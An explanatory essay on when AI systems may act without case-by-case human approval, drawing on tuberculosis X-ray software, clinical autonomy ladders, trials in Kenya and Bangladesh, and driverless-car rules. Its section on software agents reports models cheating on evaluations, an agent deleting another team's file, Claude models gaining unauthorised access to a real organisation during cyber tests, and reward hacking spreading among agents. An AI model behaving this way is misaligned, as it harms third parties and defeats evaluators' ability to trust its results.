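# Context-sensitive standards for deciding where AI systems may act autonomously

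## What it means to let an AI system act alone, and why the standard might vary

Hospitals, companies and armed forces now use AI systems that can carry out actions as well as recommend them. People deciding whether a system may act without a person approving each action usually consider how reliable it is in the place where it will work, what people would get without it, whether staff can catch its mistakes, and how its results compare with those of people. Under a context-sensitive standard, the decision can differ from one place to the next. Medicine has the most developed examples.

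Since 2021, the World Health Organization (WHO) has allowed tuberculosis programmes to use software that reads chest X-rays "in place of human readers" when they screen people aged 15 and over. The recommendation is conditional, and WHO rates the certainty of the evidence as low. According to WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale*, its expert panel looked at independent evaluations of three products, including qXR and Lunit INSIGHT CXR. With each product set to catch 90% of confirmed pulmonary tuberculosis, the panel compared the software's accuracy with that of human readers in the same studies. The two ranges overlapped so much that the panel saw little difference. It added that radiologists are scarce in many places, where general practitioners or other staff without radiology training often read the films. Those staff may be less skilled than the readers in the evaluations, so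 the comparison may have understated how well the software would perform relative to them.

Both product names also appear among the thirteen products that NICE, which issues guidance to the National Health Service in England, considered for reading the chest X-rays of adults whom family doctors refer with suspected lung cancer, but the result was different. NICE's *Recommendations* let hospitals that already use the software continue only within a formal evaluation and "only alongside clinician review". NICE found no evidence comparing clinicians' accuracy with and without the software. A randomised trial in five English hospital trusts gives some support to this caution. Clinical Services Journal's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis* reports that using AI to flag abnormal scans for early review did not significantly reduce the time from X-ray to cancer diagnosis.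 The trial tested only this kind of prioritising, not how well software would read X-rays by itself.

The comparison is imperfect because tuberculosis and lung cancer are different things to look for, and WHO's panel counted it as a drawback that the tuberculosis software cannot detect other lung disease. The consequences of a mistake also differ. People who screen positive for tuberculosis should have a confirmatory test before treatment, according to a 2025 WHO notice that the European AIDS Treatment Group reposted as *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB*. A false alarm therefore leads to a further test, but a missed case may do much more harm because no one has a reason to look again. All of these are differences in setting, which means the task, place, users, staff, equipment and operating conditions.

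Even when the task is the same, the right standard may depend on whether the software is used in a hospital with radiologists on every shift or a rural clinic with none. *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health* argues that the human right to health might require access to medical AI where evidence shows that it improves on the status quo, which has its own errors and biases. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, a paper on legal liability for misdiagnosis, warns that exporting rich countries' liability standards unchanged could keep useful tools out of the places with the worst shortages of doctors. It also warns that developers may take risky products to countries with weak regulation and leave vulnerable patients to bear the harm from errors. *Building health systems capable of leveraging AI* raises a more basic objection, that a technology-first approach overlooks the material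 conditions on which good care depends.

The clinic's patients have a poor alternative to the software, which is a reason to allow its use. But nobody on site can tell when the software is wrong, which is a reason to hold it to a higher standard. Much of the disagreement over varying the standard is about how to weigh these two facts.

### Acting alone

An AI system is deployed autonomously when its actions take effect without a person approving each case. A hospital board may have approved the system's purchase, and an engineer may check its logs every week, but neither approves what it does for a particular patient. The Cicero Institute, a US policy group, uses the same criterion in a model bill for state legislatures. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of fully autonomous AI, which may diagnose, treat, triage or prescribe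 with no need for human supervision or intervention "for each distinct case".

In the arrangement many writers call "human in the loop", a person must approve each case before anything happens. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) gives the example of software that selects candidates for a clinical trial and a researcher who reviews the selections against each patient's history. Under supervision, or "human on the loop", the system acts while a person watches and can step in. The paper's example is software that processes reports of non-serious side effects and passes the ones it cannot handle to staff, which is called escalation. The paper reserves "human on the loop" for low-risk systems, so its definition assumes an answer to the question of where supervision is enough. People can supervise dangerous systems too, and whether that supervision is enough has to be investigated.

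Some systems act without approval or supervision. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) gives the example of automated fuel injector pumps, which work too fast for anyone to oversee. Engineers build the limits into the design instead. Manheim and Homewood explain that this works because every relevant scenario can be specified in advance, and they consider it impossible to design such controls for a system whose context changes or whose scope of action is open.

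An AI system whose supervisor can intervene still counts as autonomously deployed, because its actions go ahead if the supervisor does nothing. Such supervision helps only if the supervisor understands the system and can step in before the harm occurs, and Manheim and Homewood insist on both conditions.

Approval of each case can be hollow as well. Manheim and Homewood describe systems that include a person to check a box and make no real room for that person's judgement. Officials in Utah are trying to write the difference into law. In November 2026 the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted a draft bill on clinical AI, which Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) goes through in detail. Under the draft, review counts as meaningful if a licensed clinician looks at "the specific output for the specific individual" while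 there is still time to hold it back from the patient, and is free to alter or refuse it. The drafters then rule out five practices:

- spot checks, in which the clinician sees only some of the outputs;
- checks that come too late, once the patient already has the result;
- checks that establish no more than that the software ran or that someone filled in the paperwork;
- letting the output go ahead unless the clinician stops it;
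- review by a clinician whose workload, time or information does not allow a proper judgement of each output.

The last item may matter most. The draft classes systems as "assistive" if they take no clinical action without a clinician's affirmative decision, "directive" if they act before review under an approved written protocol, and "integrated autonomous" if they diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review. If a clinician with too little time does not count as a reviewer, a hospital that cuts its reviewing staff could move a system from assistive to integrated autonomous without changing its software.

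### Capability and permission

Being able to do a task is separate from being allowed to do it. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at the oil company ExxonMobil rate each AI agent once for its abilities, such as planning a task or using software tools, and once for how much freedom the company gives it. They compare this with a workplace, where an employee may be able to do a job and still need a manager's approval first.

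In Zheng and colleagues' scheme, an agent's capability limits how much autonomy it can have, and permission within that limit depends on such things as the possible impact, who is accountable and whether anyone can undo the action. A coding agent that commits changes to a source-control repository leaves an earlier version to restore, while an agent that sends control commands to an industrial chemical process does not, so the two could be equally capable and still deserve different permissions. Zheng and colleagues applied the scheme to a data engineering agent in their own company and gave it less autonomy than its abilities would have allowed.

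The ceiling suits general-purpose agents better than narrow machines. A fuel injector's controller can do almost nothing, yet it acts without anyone's approval. Zheng and colleagues allow for such cases, writing that a less capable system may have greater freedom within a tightly constrained scope.

A pilot in Utah is a public example of the same separation between what an AI system can do and whether it is deployed to act alone. In the pilot, AI from the company Doctronic handles renewals of existing prescriptions. According to Tanner (2026), in *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, the pilot was still in a phase in which a licensed practitioner authorises every request, so the AI was not yet deployed autonomously.

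### The clinical ladder

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes the most explicit scale of permission for medicine, with five levels. The table illustrates them with a repeat prescription.

| Level | Name | What the system might do | Who authorises the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Shows the patient's drug history and latest blood results | The clinician, who decides and writes the order |
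| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommends renewing at the same dose | The clinician, who decides and writes the order |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepares the renewal, ready to send | The clinician, who must approve it before it goes out |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Sends renewals itself, for listed drugs and within set limits | Nobody at the time |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Follows the patient over months and adjusts the dose as results arrive | Nobody at the time |

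Liu and Liu mark two boundaries. Between A1 and A2, the system starts to prepare actions that are ready to execute, but each one needs explicit and informed authorisation for that case before release. Between A2 and A3, which they call the delegation boundary, that requirement ends and autonomous deployment begins. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the wider field, likewise treats drafting a set of orders for a clinician to approve and placing an order autonomously as different levels of agency.

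An AI system's level of autonomy depends on who has the authority to execute and whether a person authorises the specific case. Liu and Liu also record how strongly the output influences the decision, how far its effects reach in time and whether the system can adapt its own scope, but these features describe the arrangement without determining its level.

An autonomy level applies to a task and an action within a workflow rather than to a whole product, partly because a single product does many things. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* divides clinical work into units such as summarising notes, reviewing medication and recommending treatment. It gives each unit its own tier because an error in a summary is easier to spot and does less damage than an error in a treatment decision. Permission can even differ between patients. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI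 teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the same algorithm should act autonomously on a subset of cases and only support clinicians on the others.

Whether authorisation is real depends on the workflow. Two hospitals might run the same prescribing software with the same approval button, but in one a pharmacist checks each order against the patient's record, while in the other a doctor clears two hundred orders at the end of a shift. Liu and Liu require informed authorisation at A2, so the second hospital is arguably running the software at A3, even if its policy document says otherwise.

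Tuberculosis screening also has to be split by action. When a programme lets software read chest X-rays in place of people, the software alone decides who needs no further tuberculosis test, but it does not alone decide who gets treated, because a confirmatory test comes first.

Liu and Liu's ladder is a proposal. They say that their worked examples do not establish that any system is reliable or safe, and that independent evaluators still have to find out whether different reviewers would assign the same level. They regard greater autonomy as optional, not as an achievement, and A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a task indefinitely. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* also says that the best level depends on the clinical, ethical and safety context. Liu and Liu's companion paper on AI that moves equipment or patients, *Governing Embodied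 AI in Clinical Care* (2026), adds that competence is necessary but that permission should also depend on whether staff can recover from a failure. This means that they can notice it, interrupt it, and reverse or make up for the damage, and that the damage stays within bounds.

Such scales go back to human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) set out to give designers an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. Their ten-point scale already included the delegation boundary, between levels five and six. At level five the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level six it goes ahead unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. Under their model, designers first choose a level by its effects on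 the operator, including mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. They then consider how reliable the automation is and how much harm its decisions and actions would do if they turned out badly.

Manheim and Homewood criticize scales of this type for focusing on who decides and who acts while neglecting whether the person involved understands the situation well enough. For example, a clinician can approve every order at A2 while understanding few of them.

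### Fixed and context-sensitive standards

A ladder defines the levels of permission but not how much evidence a system needs before it may move up. Tanner reports that Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, asked whether 95 percent accuracy would be enough for a sepsis algorithm, or 80 percent, or 70, and said that nobody knows.

A fixed standard is a requirement that is the same in every setting. The Cicero Institute's bill comes close to one. A company would receive a provisional licence for its AI service and move to a full one when the service performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". The test would be the same whether or not patients in a given county can see such a provider.

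A context-sensitive standard is a requirement whose strictness depends on stated features of the setting. If officials name those features beforehand, other people can check whether they applied them, which plain discretion would not allow. The same feature can justify a looser or a stricter standard. A clinic with no specialist might face a looser one because its patients would otherwise get no specialist care, or a stricter one because no one there would catch an error.

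Uniform and context-sensitive standards can also coexist. In every country, WHO's tuberculosis recommendation covers only products that perform no worse in outside validation than those its panel reviewed in 2020. But the panel let software replace human readers partly because of the shortage of radiologists, which varies by country.

Four criteria supply the features on which a context-sensitive standard can depend.

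*Readiness* is the evidence that a system performs its task reliably in the setting where people will use it. Good results in a teaching hospital are only indirect evidence of how well the system will perform in a rural clinic.

*Available alternatives* are what the people affected would actually get if nobody deployed the system. For a patient, that may be an appointment with a specialist tomorrow, an appointment with a general practitioner in three months, or no care at all.

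*Oversight capacity* is the time, skill, information and authority that people have to detect and correct the system's errors.

The *performance gap* is the difference in results between the AI and its comparator on the same task. The comparator is the person, team, service or other system that evaluators compare the AI with, and choosing a different one can change whether the AI performs worse or better than its comparator.

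People who apply different criteria to the same system can reach opposite conclusions. In April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot pending further discussion, arguing that renewing a prescription requires a clinical reassessment. The argument for the pilot is that some patients struggle to see any clinician just to renew a drug they already take. Better accuracy would help answer the board's concern about whether the system is ready, but it wouldn't change what alternatives those patients have.

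## Readiness: evidence that the system works where it will be used

An accuracy figure describes how a system performed on one set of cases. The figure may not hold at another hospital that uses the same software with older scanners and fewer specialist nurses. Readiness therefore depends on the setting as well as the system, so a developer cannot declare a product ready without considering where it will be used.

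### Why good results may not travel

In *Medical AI and Contextual Bias*, Price (2019) explains why medical AI might do badly in the places that need it most. Developers usually train it at academic medical centres and other leading hospitals, which have experienced staff and good data. Legal and economic incentives in the United States encourage this. But much of the appeal of medical AI is that it could bring expertise to community hospitals and to rural clinics in poorer countries, where the patients and the treatments staff can offer are different. Those places also tend to have the least useful data, so developers have little they can use to correct the software.

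Price gives cancer treatment as an example. At Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer centre, doctors may reasonably give a patient a combination of powerful drugs with potentially fatal side effects, because specialist nurses are there to notice trouble and step in. A community hospital without those nurses may do better with a milder treatment. Software that learned only from the cancer centre's records could not account for this difference and would recommend the stronger drugs in both places. Comparing its recommendations with those of the centre's own specialists would not reveal the fault, because the stronger drugs are the correct choice there.

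Price calls this contextual bias and distinguishes it from the more familiar problem of software reproducing prejudice in its data. Contextual bias could arise even if the original hospital provided excellent care.

Doctors face the same problem when they train in teaching hospitals and then work elsewhere. Price accepts that much of medicine has this problem, but thinks AI makes it harder to see. People expect AI to tailor its advice to local conditions and learn from its own results, but it can do neither without data from the places where it is used. The software is also usually opaque, so poor advice may go unnoticed, whereas a doctor who moves to a rural hospital can at least see that the ward has no oncology nurse.

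Price thinks that asking local doctors to catch bad recommendations is a weak remedy. It depends on them having the knowledge and will to overrule the software, and many of the places with the most to gain have no well-trained doctors. Price is also sceptical of labels that state where developers trained a product, because they are hard to design and easy to ignore, and a clinic that obeyed them would often have to give up the software. Price would rather see public investment in data infrastructure, together with regulators who demand evidence from different settings, but warns against holding software back until it is perfect, because imperfect versions could still do underserved patients a lot of good.

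In 2019, most AI that recommended treatments was still in development, and Price could not point to a case where contextual bias had caused harm. The argument is a good reason to test locally, but only those tests can show how often problems occur.

### From benchmark to measured outcomes

Evaluators often start with a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases with known answers. Benchmarks are cheap, and anyone can run the same one on many systems. In medicine, the cases are often written descriptions of patients in which somebody has already picked out the relevant facts. Such benchmarks don't test whether a system can get those facts from a tired parent or a patient who speaks another language, as a clinician has to.

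Benchmark scores for software agents can also overstate what a model can do, because an agent can sometimes get the answer without doing the task. The US standards agency NIST examined models' attempts at 40 tasks from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and found three instances in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved a task with a solution it found online. In another benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, agents must fix old faults in public software, and they may be able to look up the later version in which programmers fixed them. The UK government's AI Security Institute has since found cheating in all of its capability evaluations, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that in the institute's cybersecurity tests, with 475 runs per model, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its runs and Claude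 4.7 Opus in 9.1%.

In local validation, evaluators run the system on records that the site already holds and compare its outputs with what later turned out to be true. Price cites a study of this general kind, in which researchers took a model trained on patients from Singapore to detect diabetic eye disease and validated it in Zambia. Such studies can show whether a system works with local patients and equipment. But old records cover only the people who came to the clinic and the facts that staff wrote down. If nobody ordered a confirmatory test for a patient, evaluators may never learn whether the system's answer was right.

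In silent running, also called shadow mode, the system receives live cases and produces outputs that nobody acts on. Staff work as usual, and evaluators compare what the system would have done with what people did. This exposes problems that may not appear in tidy historical data, such as test results that arrive late or a network that fails every afternoon, without putting patients at risk. Its main limitation is that the system's choices never take effect. If the software would have doubled a dose and the doctor left it unchanged, evaluators learn only what happened at the old dose. The difficulty grows when each action affects the next one, as in driving or in adjusting a drug over several months, because after the first disagreement the case develops from the human's choice.

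In supervised use, people act on the system's outputs, but only after a person approves each one, as practitioners have done in Utah's prescription pilot. Evaluators can now see how staff respond and how much work the system creates. However, the results reflect the combined performance of the staff and the system. Good results may mean that the software is reliable or that a careful pharmacist keeps correcting it, and a hospital needs to know which before it removes the pharmacist's review. A log of every correction would help, although it would miss errors that the pharmacist also overlooked.

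People ultimately care about whether patients recover or passengers arrive unhurt. A randomised trial can measure these outcomes better than any of the earlier evidence, but it takes time and many participants, and even a large trial may be too small to detect rare harms. The developer may also have replaced the tested system by the time the results are available.

### A trial in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested two nearly identical versions of one tool, first in supervised use and then in a randomised trial. The tool, AI Consult, is a language model inside the electronic medical record. It reads what the clinician enters and offers guidance on diagnosis and treatment without being asked. The first study covered nearly 40,000 visits. Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* reports its main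 results, a 16% reduction in diagnostic errors and a 13% reduction in treatment errors. Penda ran that study with OpenAI, whose model the tool uses.

The trial tested whether patients did better when clinicians used AI Consult. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 facilities, 52 to work with the tool and 51 without it. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care because doctors are scarce. The researchers randomised officers instead of patients because an officer who used the tool for one patient could hardly forget it when treating the next. Enrolment ran from April to July 2025, and the main analysis covered 9,347 patients.

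The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. Adjusted for differences between facilities and between officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which was not statistically significant.

The raw percentages are slightly better for the officers without AI, while the adjusted ratio is better for those with it. A likely reason is that the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 trial patients and officers without it saw 401, while at Pipeline they saw 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics tended to do worse whoever treated them, the raw comparison would mix up the effects of the clinic and the tool. The adjusted figure is the better guide,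 but it is compatible with anything from a worthwhile benefit to a slight harm. Agweyu and colleagues give a range from 13 fewer treatment failures to one more per 1,000 patients.

The officers' notes did improve. Experts reviewed notes from 2,000 visits, and the odds that an officer had recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool. The odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. Agweyu and colleagues suggest several reasons why this did not show up in the primary outcome. Much of what happens to a patient depends on things outside the clinic, and treatment failure was rarer than expected, which made a modest effect hard to detect. Penda also audits its clinicians regularly, so there was less room for improvement than there might be elsewhere. It is also possible that some officers wrote better notes without treating their patients very differently.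 Evaluators who had looked only at the notes would have expected more benefit than the trial could confirm.

The trial bears on autonomy only indirectly, because AI Consult gave advice that the officers were free to ignore, which places it at A1 on Liu and Liu's ladder. One part of the study suggests what might happen at higher levels. Experts reviewed 1,000 outputs attached to red alerts, which the tool raised when it classified the recorded care as wrong or harmful. They rated 918 of the outputs as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers fully followed the advice in only 195 cases, and the experts considered the officer's decision to follow or disregard it unjustified in 716.

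The trial cannot show how patients would have fared with the tool acting alone, because every group had a clinician. The tool depended on an officer to examine the patient and type in the findings, and without an officer no one would have been there to stop the 42 bad outputs. Red alerts are also a special group that may not resemble other cases, so they are limited evidence for a supporter of autonomy who argues that the officers were the weaker part of the arrangement.

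The trial also does not settle the question of rare harms. Patients had 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues call the assistance "safe" in their abstract but caution in their discussion that finding no difference is not evidence of equal safety. Simulations run after the trial suggested that researchers would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in events this rare, which is a serious obstacle for anyone who wants outcome evidence before granting autonomy.

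These results come from one private, urban network with electronic records and regular audits, and Agweyu and colleagues say the results may not carry over to rural or public clinics. So a version of Price's problem appears within a single country. Still, most of the reviewed advice was appropriate in Nairobi, even though developers train models like this one largely on data from rich countries. The tool's instructions to follow Kenyan treatment guidelines may have helped. Contextual bias may be manageable if somebody adapts the tool this way and then checks the results. The check has to be repeated when the model changes. The trial used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and Agweyu and colleagues describe their findings as a benchmark for that time rather than a fixed estimate of what such tools can do.

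### Operating conditions

Evidence from one setting is useful only if people know the limits of that setting. Companies that make automated cars have to write down the conditions in which a car operates, which they call its operational design domain. In an August filing, the driverless taxi company Waymo (2026) quotes California's definition, which covers geographic area, road type, speed range and environmental conditions such as weather and darkness. Waymo may also restrict its cars at certain times of day, near certain road features or in certain weather.

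In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must make a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's summary of the draft, they must describe the geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting, traffic and other road users that the car will meet.

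A list of conditions protects people only if the car can tell when it is about to leave them. The car needs live evidence as well as a map, because a road that was within the limits in the morning may be under snow by the afternoon. EVKX's *Operational Design Domain* describes such evidence, including weather data, the visibility of lane markings, the car's confidence in its estimated position, and checks on whether its sensors are working. The car also needs to respond before it reaches a limit, because if it waits until fog has blocked its cameras' view, it may no longer be able to find a safe place to stop.

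What happens next depends on the level of automation. At Level 2, the driver must take back full control. At Level 3, the car may ask a person in the vehicle to take over, but it needs a way to reduce the risk if that person does not respond. At Level 4, it must reach a minimal risk condition without relying on a driver. This often means stopping, although the safest way to stop on a quiet street may be dangerous in a tunnel. The UN rules similarly distinguish between systems with and without a person ready to take over. If the system has such a person, the car must verify that they are ready before it transfers control, according to Autocrypt's *The UN GTR for ADS*.

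Manufacturers must still show that their systems work. They may use simulation, test tracks and trials on real roads, and UN News (2026) reports that virtual testing tools must meet strict criteria for credibility. That requirement matters because simulation supplies so much of the mileage. Waymo (2020) reported more than 20 million self-driven miles and more than 15 billion simulated miles, or roughly 750 simulated miles for each real one. The UN rules also require manufacturers to monitor performance after deployment, when they can compare their systems' crash rates with those of human drivers.

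Medical software also has operating conditions, though hospitals seldom write them out so fully. WHO's recommendation on tuberculosis software, for example, applies only to people aged 15 and over. A clinic could add the X-ray machines it has tested and the lowest image quality it will accept, and the software could check both. A member of staff would have to report when the clinic had run out of confirmatory tests, because the software could not tell that from an X-ray.

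The larger difference is in the fallback. A car that pulls over leaves its passengers late but usually unharmed. When medical software declines a case, the patient still needs care, and if nobody at the clinic can take over, stopping may be no safer than continuing.

### Software agents and mistaken surroundings

A software agent's setting consists largely of the networks it can reach, the accounts it can use and its instructions. Testers can get these wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes three tests in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and a longer analysis. In all four, the model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection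 open. None of the instructions specified which systems the exercise covered.

Anthropic at first treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as part of the simulation in their written reasoning. Its later analysis found that the models had also discounted strong evidence to the contrary. Researchers reran Claude Mythos 5 from points partway through its test and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the surroundings were real had little effect on the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the task history were much more likely to conclude that it came from a real system.

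Another model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, although reruns suggested this was partly luck. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise.

An automated car has to notice when it is leaving its operating conditions, and these agents had plenty of evidence that they had left theirs. Mythos 5 tended to interpret that evidence in ways that let the task continue. Developers therefore cannot rely on an agent to work out where it is operating. They have to isolate the test network and confirm from outside that the isolation works. Anthropic believes this would have prevented the incidents. It also considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out an attack and the safeguards switched off for the tests would be running.

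Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed problems this severe. It has since built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, in which that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. For two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the figure was about 30%, and they did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is cautious about the result because it is hard to know from such a test what the newer models would do in a real system.

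Models also differ widely in how often they cheat on ordinary work. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which agents built on 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives results from across the range.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
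|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. Small differences in the table may mean little. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and the bottom is far too wide to be chance. Two of Google's models are almost 55 points apart, so a buyer cannot rely on the developer's name. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself.

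The models also rank differently depending on the hazard. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. A company whose agent reads email from strangers might reasonably give that result more weight than the cheating rate.

An agent's low cheating rate may hold only when it works alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents, many of which could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so most of the time once they had seen a teammate cheat. When the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it went on to cheat, and 34% still did when an AI reviewer had rejected it. In networks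 of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A company that deploys a team of agents therefore needs to test them as a team, even if it has already tested one alone.

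## Available alternatives: what people would get without the system

If a hospital refuses an AI system because the evidence for it is weak, its patients will get the existing service, perhaps after a long wait, or no care at all. On one view, whoever makes the decision is answerable for these results of refusal as well as for any mistakes the system would make if approved.

Vota (2025), in *When Does NOT Using AI in LMIC Healthcare Become Unethical?*, argues that withholding AI from healthcare in low- and middle-income countries will soon be as hard to defend as withholding any other life-saving treatment. Vota cites a WHO estimate that the world is short of 2.8 million physicians, thinks these countries will never train enough, and concludes that in many places the choice is "between AI-assisted care and no care at all".

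Vota wants AI to help health workers, not replace them. In a comment on the article, a reader named Chris Zielinski objects that AI cannot take responsibility for errors, so a trained person has to manage it, and asks how it would ease staffing if a physician must be present every time. If patients lack care because there is no physician, a tool that needs a physician's approval for each case will not help them much. Scarcity is therefore a stronger argument for autonomous deployment than for the assistance Vota recommends.

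Consider a hypothetical district where 1,000 people have tuberculosis. Three hundred of them reach the hospital, where a radiologist recognises 90% of cases and so finds 270. Software on a mobile X-ray truck recognises only 80%, but the truck reaches 700 people with the disease, including the 300 who would have gone to the hospital, so it finds 560. The software finds about twice as many cases because it reaches more people. But the hospital's patients do worse, because the software finds only 240 of their cases, compared with the radiologist's 270. The district would find the most cases, 590, by keeping the radiologist at the hospital and using the software for the other 400 people the truck reaches.

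### Working out the alternative

To make this comparison for a real place, officials need to know whom the current service reaches, how soon and how well it helps them, and what happens to everyone else.

Clinic registers leave out people who never came, so officials may need to survey the whole population. In a 2016 national survey in the Philippines, 26% of the people found to have tuberculosis had no symptoms, so routine services had missed them (cited in Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026, *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*). In a study from rural South Africa, the figure was almost 80% (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond overall accuracy*, a review of tuberculosis software). A programme with nobody to read X-rays might ask people about their symptoms instead. Judging by these two figures, that would miss about a quarter of cases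 in the Philippines and most cases in rural South Africa.

A late laboratory result may never reach the patient. Carnimeo and colleagues worked in Tondo, a crowded district of Manila where people move often, and staff there stressed the need for quick results.

How well the service works depends on who provides it. WHO's panel noted that the people who read chest X-rays are often not radiologists. WHO also found that readers differ substantially from one another, and that the same reader can judge the same kind of film differently on different occasions. In the South African study, even expert radiologists judged the X-rays of 19 out of 99 people with confirmed tuberculosis to be normal.

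It is hardest to establish what happens to everyone else. More than ten million people develop tuberculosis each year, and more than 3 million of them are never reported to health authorities, according to *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*. Some of these 3 million may be getting treatment that the government doesn't know about, since Carnimeo and colleagues list poor reporting by private clinics among the causes of the gap in the Philippines.

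### Diabetic eye exams in Bangladesh

The B-PRODUCTIVE trial in Bangladesh compared an autonomous system with the service patients would otherwise have had, on the same premises and over the same period. Diabetes can damage the retina before a person notices anything wrong, so people with diabetes need regular eye exams, but specialists who can do them are scarce. The trial, reported in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues, 2023), tested whether a clinic could see more patients if AI did some of the exams.

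The clinic had three specialists and far more demand than it could meet. The researchers randomised whole clinic days, 51 with AI diagnosis and 54 without. Patients with diabetes could take part if they had no symptoms or history of diabetic eye disease, and all 993 participants had the AI exam whichever day they came. On AI days, patients whom the system cleared finished their visit without seeing a specialist. On the other days, every patient saw a specialist. The specialists were not told which days were AI days, though they might have guessed from the harder cases.

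Abramoff and colleagues chose a clinic with an overfull queue because, in a clinic that runs on appointments, schedulers would have had to decide beforehand how many extra patients to book on AI days. The number of patients seen would then have reflected the schedulers' guess.

On AI days the clinic completed 1.59 visits by patients with diabetes per specialist hour, compared with 1.14 on other days, an increase of 40%. For all patients, the figures were 4.05 and 3.36. The specialists themselves saw about 1.12 patients with diabetes an hour on both kinds of day (858 in 763 hours on AI days and 920 in 819 hours on other days). The gain came from 331 visits that the AI completed alone, two-thirds of the visits it was allowed to complete alone.

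The argument that refusing to use AI harms patients depends on which patients gained from its use. Abramoff and colleagues report that the freed specialist appointments went to patients with diabetes who were not eligible for the AI exam. The patients whom the AI cleared would have seen a specialist on a day without the AI. They therefore had an alternative, and they took on the risk of an AI error while other patients got the appointments.

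That risk may be small. Measured against human graders, the system correctly cleared 84.0% of patients without referable eye disease and caught 93.9% of those with it, so about six in every hundred patients with the disease would get a false all-clear. Abramoff and colleagues argue that the system is more accurate than specialists, citing earlier US trials that used a stricter reference standard. If that also holds in Bangladesh, the patients it cleared were no worse off and waited less.

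Completing more visits may not improve patients' health. The clinic scheduled 0.61 treatments for diabetic eye disease per day with AI and 0.70 without, not a significant difference. The trial is good evidence that the system can free specialists' time, but much weaker evidence that refusing it would cause people to lose their sight.

Abramoff and colleagues acknowledge their study's main limits. It covered one health system in a low-income country, with three specialists and an AI that diagnoses a single disease. They expect the result to be relevant to other clinics with overfull queues but urge caution about applying it elsewhere. Abramoff is affiliated with Digital Diagnostics, a company that sells AI for diabetic eye exams.

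### Tuberculosis software in place of a reader

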